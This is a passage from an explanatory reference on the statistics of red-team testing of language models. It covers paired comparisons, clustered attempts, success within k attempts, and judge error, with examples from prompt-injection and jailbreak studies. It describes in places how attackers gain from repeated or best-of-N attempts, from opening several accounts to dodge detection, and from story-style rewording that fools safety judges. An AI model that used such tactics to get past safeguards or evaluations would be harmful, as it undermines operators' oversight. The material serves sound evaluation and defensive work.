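Testers usually give both systems the same goals, which calls for a paired test. Goals on which both systems fail, or neither does, don't show which is more robust, so the test uses only b, the number of goals on which only the first system fails, and c, the number on which only the second does. If the systems are equally vulnerable, each of these b + c goals is equally likely to count towards b or c, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that such tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed results, and by convention a result is significant if this is below 0.05.

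Pairing can make a comparison much more precise. Suppose the systems with 30 and 48 successes had faced the same 1,000 goals, and both had failed on 28 of them. Then the first system failed alone on two goals and the second failed alone on 20. The margin of error for the 1.8-point difference shrinks from 1.7 points to about 0.9. The gain is smaller if the systems fail on different goals.

### Nineteen hijacked tasks against eleven

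*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on the same 40 tasks. The study used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to each collect successful attacks on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

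The copy trained on the larger collection was more vulnerable. The highest success rate of any of the three attacks was 47.5% against that copy and 27.5% against the other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* gives these rates as 19 and 11 hijacked tasks and warns that the test is small.

If the pairing is ignored, the difference is 20 points with a margin of about 21, just short of significance. The paired result depends on how many tasks both copies failed, and only b − c, which is 8, can be determined from the two rates. If the first copy also failed all 11 tasks that the second copy failed, b is 8, c is 0 and the p-value is 0.008. If no task defeated both copies, b is 19, c is 11 and the p-value is 0.20. The difference is significant only if at most two tasks defeated the second copy but not the first.

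Other comparisons on the same 40 tasks in this study show how much the size of the gap matters. He and colleagues compared their defence, PIPETTE, with two existing ones, SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign. The rows for SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign use the stronger of the study's two attacks that revise their text as they go. The p-values are calculated from the published rates.

| Comparison | Hijacked tasks out of 40 | Lowest possible p-value | Highest possible p-value |
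|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PISmith's attacks vs RL-Hammer's (Qwen3-4B) | 19 vs 11 | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| SecOPD vs PIPETTE (Qwen3.6-27B) | 12 vs 2 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Meta-SecAlign vs PIPETTE (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5 vs 1 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The SecOPD result is significant regardless of how the tasks overlapped. The Meta-SecAlign result, five hijacked tasks versus one, can't be significant, because a paired test of this kind needs at least six tasks on which the outcomes differ, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 0.05.

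He and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on both collections and tried a second training method on both models, which makes four comparisons in total. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of them. In the three new comparisons, though, it was worse by one task, worse by two tasks, and better by one task. The count of three out of four adds little evidence, because four coin tosses come up heads at least three times in 31% of cases.

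How much this weakens the study depends on the claim. Help Net Security wrote that the tool with more working attacks "produced the weaker defense", but 19 against 11 is only suggestive evidence for that. The data better support the weaker claim by He and colleagues that more success in finding attacks doesn't guarantee a more robust agent after training. The interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in PISmith's favour to 41 points against it, which leaves almost no room for the larger collection to have helped much in that comparison. But the interval doesn't account for randomness in training, and another copy trained on the same attacks might have scored differently.

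None of these rates should be compared with a threshold. According to Help Net Security, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. A rate of 27.5% on such tasks does not estimate how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

### When attempts are not independent

Repeating attempts at the same goals can add less information than testing new goals. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If every goal has a 3% success rate per attempt, the attempts are equivalent to 1,000 independent trials. The interval is then 2.1% to 4.3%, and the system passes a 5% threshold. But if attempts at three goals always succeed and attempts at the other 97 always fail, the tester learns no more than from one attempt at each goal. The interval is then 1.0% to 8.5%, and the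 verdict is undecided.

Most real tests are somewhere in between. For clusters of m attempts each, a standard approximation is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ (rho) measures how similar the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In the example, a ρ of 0.15 reduces 1,000 attempts to an effective 426, which is already too few for a measured rate of 3% to pass.

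Clustering can also make one successful trick look like a general effect. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that authorise payments, compared single messages with longer conversations. In one category of attack, single messages led to 1 unauthorised transfer in 2,184 attempts, and conversations led to 112 in 2,183. If the attempts were independent, chance could not explain the difference. However, the increase came from one technique, involving forged receipts, in one cluster of sessions. Across five other categories, the totals were 9 in 34,453 for single messages and 18 in 32,730 for conversations. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that this technique works better in a conversation, but weak evidence that conversations help attackers in general.

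### Cisco's three-point rule

In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) based a rule for releasing models on differences of a few points. They tested 15 commercial models, each with 2,006 single-turn prompts, where the attacker sends one message and gets one reply. They also ran multi-turn attacks, where the attacker adapts over a conversation, with about 466 attacks per model in about 97 conversations.

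Conley and Chang advise checking each new release on the three attack techniques and three types of content with the highest success rates. If any of the six gets worse by more than three points, the developer could hold the release for review. They chose three points because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-turn rate, which was 2.11 points.

That margin applies to one measured rate, but the rule concerns the difference between two. If the old and new releases are tested on separate sets of prompts, the margin for the difference is 2.11 × √2, or about 2.98 points. A three-point difference therefore just exceeds the margin, but only if the comparison uses all 2,006 prompts.

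The rule is meant for individual techniques and content types, which have fewer prompts. Suppose one has 200 prompts and a success rate of 27.5%, close to the average that Cisco found for hate speech. The margin for the difference between releases is then almost nine points. Even if the new release is as vulnerable as the old, it has about a 25% chance of appearing more than three points worse. With six such checks, false alarms would be common. Using the same prompts for both releases would reduce the noise, perhaps by a lot, since much of it comes from which prompts are drawn. Conley and Chang also propose only a review, and some unnecessary reviews may be acceptable if the rule catches real declines.

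For models with low success rates, the three-point rule can instead miss real changes. GPT-5.4's overall single-turn rate was 2.74%. On 2,006 prompts, the margin of error for a difference between two releases at about that rate is one point, so a rise to 5.7% would be far larger than chance would explain. That rise would more than double the rate and take it over a 5% threshold, but the rule wouldn't flag it if applied to the overall rate.

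The rule also doesn't work for multi-turn results. SC Media describes it without mentioning that Cisco based it on single-turn tests, so a reader might apply it to both. Claude Opus 4.6 had a multi-turn success rate of 16.2%. Cisco treated the roughly 466 attacks as independent, which gives a margin of 3.3 points. But attacks within a conversation share its history, and if their outcomes always agreed, the effective number of trials would be 97 and the margin 7.3 points. The margin for a difference between two releases would be between 4.7 and 10.4 points, so a three-point change could easily be noise.

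The choice of unit can change which models appear to differ. Claude Opus 4.5 had a multi-turn attack success rate of 11.2%, five points below Opus 4.6. The margin of error for this difference is 4.4 points if attacks are the unit and 9.6 if conversations are, so the gap is significant only if attacks are the unit. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a rate of 88.3% with reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on, a difference far outside the margin for either unit.

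Cisco also recommends a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. This flagged eight of the 15 models, including GPT-5.2, with a gap of 18.8 points, but not Opus 4.6, with a gap of 12.6. Under the three-outcome rule, both are undecided because the intervals for both gaps include 15, even if every attack counts as an independent trial. Again, this matters little if the only consequence is a review, but a buyer shouldn't treat the flag as evidence that the two models' true gaps fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

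Conley and Chang publish margins of error to discourage people from reading too much into small differences in rank, but acknowledge that their method may understate the uncertainty for small groups. Their smallest groups contain five attacks on one model in one content category. If all five fail, the one-sided upper bound on the success rate is 45%.

### Repeating the whole test

The formulas for sampling error can also leave out variation between runs of a test. An early example is DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences on image classifiers, whose developers reported no error bars. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) ran DEEPSEC's version of one simple attack 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Carlini concluded that with this much variation, many of DEEPSEC's pairwise comparisons would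 not be statistically significant.

One of DEEPSEC's comparisons used 1,000 images, for which the formula for independent trials predicts a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. A tester who ran the attack once would have calculated a margin of error of about three points. But with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, two runs of the same attack would differ by more than 6.5 points half the time.

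These figures are old and come from one attack on image classifiers, so they don't show how much results vary for a current language model. Most language models generate text partly at random and can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. A tester can check for this variation by running the whole test several times and comparing the scatter with what the formula predicts. If the scatter is much larger, each run should count as a single observation. Treated this way, Carlini's 16 runs give a 95% interval for the mean of about 29% to 36%, though any one of them could easily have come out at 20% or 45%.

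## How do repeated attempts magnify a small difference?

An attacker who fails can usually try again, and for many purposes one success is enough. Two systems whose attack success rates differ by a fraction of a percentage point on a single attempt can therefore differ by more than 20 points after 100 attempts, and the threshold for calling a system secure can fall between them.

### From one attempt to many

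Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

rate within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Take two systems with per-attempt rates of 0.2% and 0.5%. Both easily pass a threshold of 1% per attempt. The formula gives these rates for more attempts:

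| Attempts | First system | Second system | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 18.1% | 39.4% | 21.3 |
| 300 | 45.2% | 77.8% | 32.6 |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 99.3% | 12.8 |

If the threshold is instead 25% within 100 attempts, the first system passes and the second fails. This threshold is much stricter than 1% per attempt, though it may look more lenient, because it corresponds to a per-attempt rate of about 0.29%. A system at exactly 1% per attempt would reach 63% within 100 attempts.

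When p × k is small, the success rate within k attempts is close to p × k, so the gap between the two rates grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. The gap here is widest at around 300 attempts, then shrinks as both rates approach 100%.

Repetition can also hide a difference. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied "best-of-N" attacks, in which the attacker resubmits a harmful request up to N times and needs only one harmful answer. One defence cut the per-attempt success rate on a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 50% to 33%. But after 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, only two fewer requests had succeeded at least once with the defence than without it.

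Repeated attempts also magnify sampling error. If a tester sees two successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the 95% interval for the per-attempt success rate is about 0.05% to 0.73%. The corresponding interval for the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 5% to 52%, so the tester can't tell whether that chance is above or below a 25% threshold.

### When some goals are harder than others

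The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard, which is rarely true. If 100 goals each have a per-attempt success rate of 0.5%, an attacker with 100 attempts per goal will achieve about 39 of them. If one goal has a rate of 50% and the other 99 have a rate of zero, the average is still 0.5%, but the attacker can achieve only one goal, however many attempts he makes.

For a given average, the formula gives the highest possible success rate within k attempts, provided that every attempt at the same goal has the same chance of success. A second success on a goal adds nothing to the count, so the rate is lower when successes are concentrated on easy goals. The lowest possible rate is the per-attempt average, which occurs when attacks always work on a few goals and never on the rest. Within 100 attempts, the success rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 18% for the system at 0.2%, and from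 0.5% to 39% for the system at 0.5%. Because these ranges overlap, the per-attempt rates alone don't show which system is safer against a persistent attacker.

Published results are usually below the formula's prediction. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribes a chart of prompt injection results from Anthropic's announcement of that model. Here are the results, with the formula's prediction for ten attempts:

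| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Formula for 10 | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% |

For 100 attempts, the formula predicts a success rate above 99% for every model, which overestimates the rate for Opus 4.5 by 36 points. It also poorly predicts how the gaps between models change. Sonnet and Haiku are one point apart after one attempt and 13 points apart after 100, while the gap between Haiku and GPT-5.1 shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.2.

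VentureBeat attributes the Opus 4.5 figures to coding environments, apparently by mistake. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and Anthropic's system card for the model describes a Gray Swan benchmark with the same numbers of attempts (1, 10 and 100). The attacks in that benchmark came from a public arena and had already worked on several models. The coding test in the system card used 1 and 200 attempts. Between the two, the success rate rose from 0.3% to 10.0% when the model reasoned at length, and from 0.7% to 17.5% when it didn't. The formula predicts 45% and 75% for 200 attempts.

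Anthropic has since replaced that Gray Swan benchmark with one that has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. In its July 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, while the older Opus 4.8 had 0.5% and 5.5%. The formula predicts 3.0% and 7.2% within 15. Rounding can't fully explain why the Opus 5 rate is lower than predicted, since even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give a prediction of 2.2%. The gap between the two models grew from 0.3 points to 3.5, so repetition magnified it, though by slightly less than the formula predicts.

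### One average, different spreads

Anthropic's July system card also shows how much the spread of success rates across goals matters. In two of its tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.54% in computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. From those averages, the formula predicts at least one success in about two-thirds of the scenarios in each test. But the attacker succeeded at least once in only 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. In that one computer-use scenario, about 15 of the 200 attempts worked.

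A large difference in the per-attempt rate can also almost disappear over repeated attempts. In the browser test, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios and no safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. But at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5. In those scenarios, typically about four of the ten attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with only one or two against Sonnet 5. On this test, a buyer worried about a single attempt should clearly prefer Sonnet 5, but has little reason to prefer either model if an attacker can make ten attempts.

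Zhang and colleagues found an even larger mismatch when they compared two defences for Gemma-2-9B, an older open-weight model from Google. One defence, SAGE, instructs the model to assess each request before answering it. The other is a separate classifier that blocks requests it classifies as harmful. Attacks got past SAGE in 0.23% of attempts and past the classifier in 4.44%, about 19 times as often. Yet within 100 attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 12 of the 100 requests with SAGE and 10 with the classifier, a difference that could be due to chance.

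The attacker in this comparison sent the same disguised text every time. The classifier treats identical text almost identically, so repeating a request will probably produce the same result. With SAGE, the model generates a new safety assessment in each answer, so every attempt is another chance for the assessment to be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues removed the randomness from the model's output, the number of successful requests fell from 12 to 0 with SAGE, from 10 to 9 with the classifier, and from 97 to 74 with no defence.

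Results that depend on a few lucky attempts are hard to reproduce. In another round against SAGE on Gemma, 22 of 10,000 attempts succeeded (0.22%), spread over 15 of the 100 requests. With so few successes, at least eight of those requests must have succeeded exactly once. A re-run found successes on only eight requests. Under a threshold of 10% of requests succeeding within 100 attempts, the system would have failed the first time and passed the second. The study's 95% interval for the first result was 5 to 17 requests, which includes the re-run's result. Across the whole study, changing the random seed moved the per-attempt rate by at most 0.32 percentage points.

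### Counting attempts fairly

Two success rates are directly comparable only if k is the same for both. The jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised allowed one method 392 responses per goal, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and the other method only one. They point out that a goal with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. If all goals were equally hard, a success rate of 0.56% per response would produce the first method's 89%. The other method refined its attack over 500 steps, but the study sampled a single response to the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have used 392 of the 500 intermediate versions.

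They also ran their own version of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses at each randomness setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the share of goals with at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. More randomness made attacks less likely to work on many goals, but it raised the chance of success on others from practically zero to a small one, which can make at least one success in 49 attempts likely.

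Repeating a request can therefore rival a sophisticated attack. On a different set of 160 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each one 50 times without any jailbreak, using a setting that made its responses highly random. At least one response was judged a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, although the two studies used different judges. These models are old, but a new attack scored on many attempts should still have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

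Rates with different values of k can still show which system did better if the system with the higher rate faced fewer attempts. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate was 3.1% for a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% within 15 attempts against Opus 5. More attempts can only raise Sol's rate, so Opus 5 did better on this benchmark.

A reported success rate may be per attempt even when the attacker gets many attempts. According to Anthropic's account of its browser defences, an adaptive attacker gets 100 attempts per environment, and 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If every environment were equally vulnerable, that rate would mean a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

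Extra attempts also have to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that in an early version of their test, the attacker sent identical text to a model set to respond almost deterministically, so the 100 attempts were effectively one attempt repeated. They corrected the setting and reran everything. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, while allowing for defences that return a standard refusal.

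### Successes that don't repeat

Counting a goal as achieved after any success is appropriate if the attacker needs only one, but someone who wants to sell a jailbreak or use it many times needs it to work reliably. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if it passes all k evaluations. If every jailbreak had the same probability p of passing each evaluation, the success rate would be p^k, which falls as k rises.

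The tests covered four automated attack methods, five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and two judge models. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one out of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. The success rate of one method, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%. If all of PAIR's jailbreaks had been equally reliable, the formula would have given 66%, so here too some goals were easier than others. The ranking of the attack methods didn't change.

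Much of this instability came from the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, ten evaluations gave the same rate as one. The drop of 12 to 24 points is therefore good evidence that borderline answers can get different verdicts on different occasions, but weak evidence that jailbroken models return to refusing. Some of the comparisons used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points. When one success is enough, judge errors raise the rate instead, because every extra attempt is another chance for a false success.

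Attackers can also select jailbreaks that work reliably. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that had succeeded ten times in a row during their creation, the share that later succeeded in all ten evaluations rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

### How many attempts does an attacker get?

The right k depends on what the attacker can do and what counts as harm. An attacker who plants an instruction on a public web page may get only one attempt at each visitor's agent. For each user, k is then one, or the number of hostile pages their agent will read. But the attacker may need to hijack only one of 1,000 visiting agents, so k is 1,000 for the attacker and for the company that runs all the agents. If the agents use the same model and read the same text, these attempts aren't independent, and the formula could greatly overstate the chance that at least one succeeds.

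A chatbot user can make hundreds of attempts at the same goal, changing the wording after each refusal. With an open-weight model, they can practise on their own computer without anyone noticing, so a limit of 100 attempts would be hard to justify.

The right measure also depends on the kind of harm. If every success costs money, as with fraudulent payments, the expected loss depends on the average per-attempt rate and the number of attempts, regardless of how the successes are spread. If the first success reveals the one secret the attacker wants, the rate of at least one success within k attempts is the better measure.

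Anthropic describes its own tests with many attempts as deliberately permissive. The attacker can practise on the test scenarios themselves, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This is a reasonable argument for a smaller k, but its strength depends on how good the detection is. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of getting the attacker blocked. The chance that he succeeds before that happens is

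p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If d is 5%, the overall success rate is 3.9% for the system with a per-attempt rate of 0.2% and 9.1% for the system with a per-attempt rate of 0.5%. Both are well below the 25% threshold. But if the attacker can open five accounts, the rates rise to 18% and 38%, almost the same as for 100 attempts with no detection. An operator who wants to rely on detection therefore also has to make new accounts hard to get.

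Willison draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the Opus 4.5 chart, arguing that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will eventually trick the model. For an agent that can send money or private files, a success rate of one in three within ten attempts is far too high, so his advice seems right unless something outside the model limits the number of attempts.

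### Extrapolating to more attempts

A tester who keeps the result of every attempt can calculate the rate for any smaller k without assuming that goals are equally hard. If s of m attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a success is

1 − C(m − s, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in 100 attempts gives a 10% chance for k = 10. Zhang and colleagues average this over all goals to get the rate within k attempts. The calculation only works up to m, though, and says nothing about attempt number 101.

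Estimating the success rate beyond 100 attempts requires a guess about the goals on which no attack has yet succeeded. The Opus 4.5 results fit a simple model in which attacks work 7.5% of the time on 63% of goals and never work on the other 37%. This model gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100, very close to the reported figures, and its rate never rises above 63%. If attacks on the resistant 37% instead worked once in 10,000 attempts, the rate within 100 would be 63.3%, so a test with 100 attempts per goal could hardly distinguish the two cases, but the rate within 10,000 would be about 86%.

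The simple picture doesn't hold for every model either. For Gemini 3 Pro, it gives 71% within ten attempts, compared with the reported 60.7%. Assuming a smoother spread of difficulty can also give wrong predictions. A beta distribution, a common choice for rates that vary between goals, can match the first two Opus 4.5 figures, but if fitted to those alone it predicts about 85% within 100 attempts, which is 22 points too high.

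All these calculations also assume that the attacker doesn't improve. Anthropic's coding attacker could refine its attacks over the 200 attempts against Opus 4.5, but the result was still far below the formula's prediction. Differences between scenarios must therefore have outweighed whatever the attacker learned, though a more capable attacker might learn faster.

The attack success rate within k attempts can't fall as k rises, so a system whose true rate is above the threshold within 100 attempts will also be above it within 1,000. A system that passes at 100 could still fail at 1,000, so it needs another test at the higher number.

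## How far can the judge and the test set-up move the rate?

Testing more goals reduces sampling error, but it does not correct for a judge that counts harmless answers as successes or a set-up that makes an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. These systematic errors can be larger than the attack success rate itself when that rate is near a low threshold.

### How a secure system can fail

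A judge can miss real successes, and it can count failures as successes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. If the true rate is a, real successes add TPR × a to the measured rate and failures add FPR × (1 − a). On average, then,

measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Suppose the threshold is 1% and a system's true attack success rate is 0.5%, so it should pass. The judge detects 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. In 10,000 attempts, it will on average count 45 of the 50 real successes and about 100 of the 9,950 failures. The measured rate is then about 1.4%, so the system fails, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

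A judge that labels 99% of failed attacks correctly counts the other 1% as successes. Even a system that resisted every attack would then have an expected measured attack success rate of 1%, so the judge is useless for a 1% threshold. Its false positive rate would have to be far below the threshold.

Missed successes affect the measured rate more when the true rate is higher. The same judge overstates true rates below about 9% and understates those above, so it would measure a true rate of 60% as about 54%. With a 5% threshold, that error would not change the verdict. A false pass is more likely when the true rate is just above the threshold and the judge misses many successes but produces few false positives.

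When the judge overcounts successes, a larger test makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Suppose a system's true rate is 0.5% and the threshold is 1%. If the judge counts 14 successes in 1,000 attempts, the 95% interval is 0.8% to 2.3%, so the verdict is undecided. If it counts 145 in 10,000, the interval is 1.2% to 1.7%, and the system wrongly fails.

### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows the judge's TPR and FPR can solve the formula for the true rate:

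a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. In the example, (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) recovers the true rate of 0.5%.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the TPR and FPR by having people label some of the responses that the judge scored. An error in the FPR changes the corrected rate by about the same amount. In the example, overestimating the FPR by 0.1 points lowers the corrected rate by 0.11 points. Suppose people label 1,000 responses as failed attacks, and the judge counted 10 of them as successes. The estimated FPR is 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected attack success rate is about 1.0%, right on the threshold,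 if the true FPR is 0.5%, and negative if it is 1.8%.

Lee and colleagues give a variance for the corrected rate that combines all the sources of sampling error. In this reference's terms, the standard error is

√(m(1 − m)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁) / (TPR − FPR),

where m is the measured rate over n attempts, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of failures and successes that people have confirmed. With 10,000 attempts, 1,000 confirmed failures and 100 confirmed successes, the 95% margin around the corrected 0.5% is about 0.74 points. With unlimited attempts it would still be 0.69, because only the first term shrinks as n grows.

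When a is small, the FPR term dominates the formula, so most of the labels should go to failed attacks. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind and using the results to allocate the rest. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. That would help a tester distinguish 30% from 60%, but not 0.5% from 1%.

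A tester can adjust the threshold instead of correcting the measured rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a threshold α on the true rate into a threshold of FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α on the measured rate, then lowers it to allow for sampling error in the test and in the estimates of TPR and FPR. In the example, the 1% threshold becomes 1.89%. With 1,000 confirmed failures and a 5% risk of passing a system whose true rate is exactly 1%, the threshold drops to 1.33%, so the measured rate of 1.445% is still too high. With 2,000 confirmed failures, the threshold is 1.46% and the system just passes.

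That is more work than doing without the judge. People could usually decide the same case by labelling a random sample of about 1,100 attempts themselves. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which an imperfect judge improves on human labels alone, and a judge whose false positives outnumber its real successes by two to one is unlikely to meet them.

When the measured rate is low, checking by hand every response that the judge counts as a success needs fewer labels. Of the 145 such responses here, people would confirm 45, or 0.45% of all attempts, with an interval whose upper limit is 0.60%. This removes the false positives but doesn't account for successes the judge missed. To estimate those, the tester could run the judge on 100 known successes. If it detects 90, its TPR is probably at least 83%, so the true rate is probably no higher than about 0.73%. The system then passes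 with 245 labels, provided that the judge's miss rate on this system is no higher than on the 100 known successes.

### Two systems with the same judge

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, "conceptual coherence", is that comparing the true rates makes sense, which it wouldn't if one attacker had far more attempts than the other. The second, "measurement validity", is that the measured rates are accurate.

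Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured rates are 46% and 60%, a 14-point difference between equally vulnerable systems, because the judge makes different mistakes on each. These figures imply a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

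Near a threshold, a much smaller discrepancy is enough to change the verdict. If two systems both have a true rate of 3% and the judge's TPR is 90% on both, an FPR of 1% on the first and 3% on the second gives measured rates of 3.7% and 5.6%. With a 5% threshold, the first system passes and the second fails.

Beyer and colleagues found that the choice of judge affected the result of OpenAI's published comparison of two older models, its own o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 313 harmful requests, the attack success rates according to an automated judge were roughly 12.5% for o1 and 21.1% for Claude, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). According to human labels, the rates were 8% and 10%, and the difference wasn't significant (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge overstated Claude's rate by 11 points and o1's by less than five. Beyer and colleagues read the automated results off a chart,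 so those figures are approximate, but an error of a point or so wouldn't explain the discrepancy.

A judge's error rates can depend on how a model phrases its answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe response for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also suggest that some attacks produce confused or invented answers that judges are more likely to count as successes. They therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

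The same problem limits the correction formula, since a TPR and FPR measured on one model's answers may be wrong for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses one set of human labels to correct several models' scores justify this and report how much the judge's quality differs between models. It warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one appear better.

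### What audits of judges have found

The most pessimistic audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). It took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and sent them to four open-weight models using five methods, one of which was to ask directly. StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, scored the answers. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers that StrongREJECT had counted as harmful, and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round, with 78% beside the harmful answers.) The labellers weren't especially strict, since they counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't have worked.

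The audit then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. HarmBench's own judge scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes almost all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

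The sample was harder to judge than a typical test, so these results don't mean that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use. StrongREJECT had already classified every answer in the sample as harmful, so the harmless ones were those most likely to confuse another judge. The sample also left out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and are easy to classify. It can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had classified as safe.

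For the same reason, the 22% is the judge's precision (the share of its reported successes that are real), not its accuracy. Precision is low whenever real successes are rare. With a true rate of 0.5% and a TPR of 90%, an FPR of only 1.6% would produce a precision of 22%. The audit is therefore compatible with a judge that classifies over 98% of failures correctly, though such a judge would still be unusable at a 1% threshold.

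*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved an attack that tries many variations of each request from first place to last. The correction is a useful warning, but it ignores successes the judge missed, and it can lower the rate too much when the judge flags several answers for the same goal. If five flagged answers each have an independent 22% chance of being a real success, there is about a 70% chance that at least one is. The audit therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

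A smaller study, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), tested how often judges miss harmful answers. It used a language model to rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in the style of a story. The human labels stayed the same, but the share of harmful answers that HarmBench's judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. Two other judges' miss rates rose by 20 and 10 percentage points. A fourth judge, LLaMA Guard, missed slightly fewer harmful answers but wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones.

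With only 50 harmful answers, the increase from 12% to 36% is a change from six misses to 18. It would still be significant in a paired test (p below 0.03), however the two sets of misses overlapped. It could also easily change a verdict. For a system with a true rate of 7%, a judge with these miss rates and no false positives would report 6.2% for plain answers and 4.5% for stories. With a 5% threshold, the system would fail with plain answers and pass with stories. A developer could accidentally lower the reported rate in this way by training a model to write more vividly.

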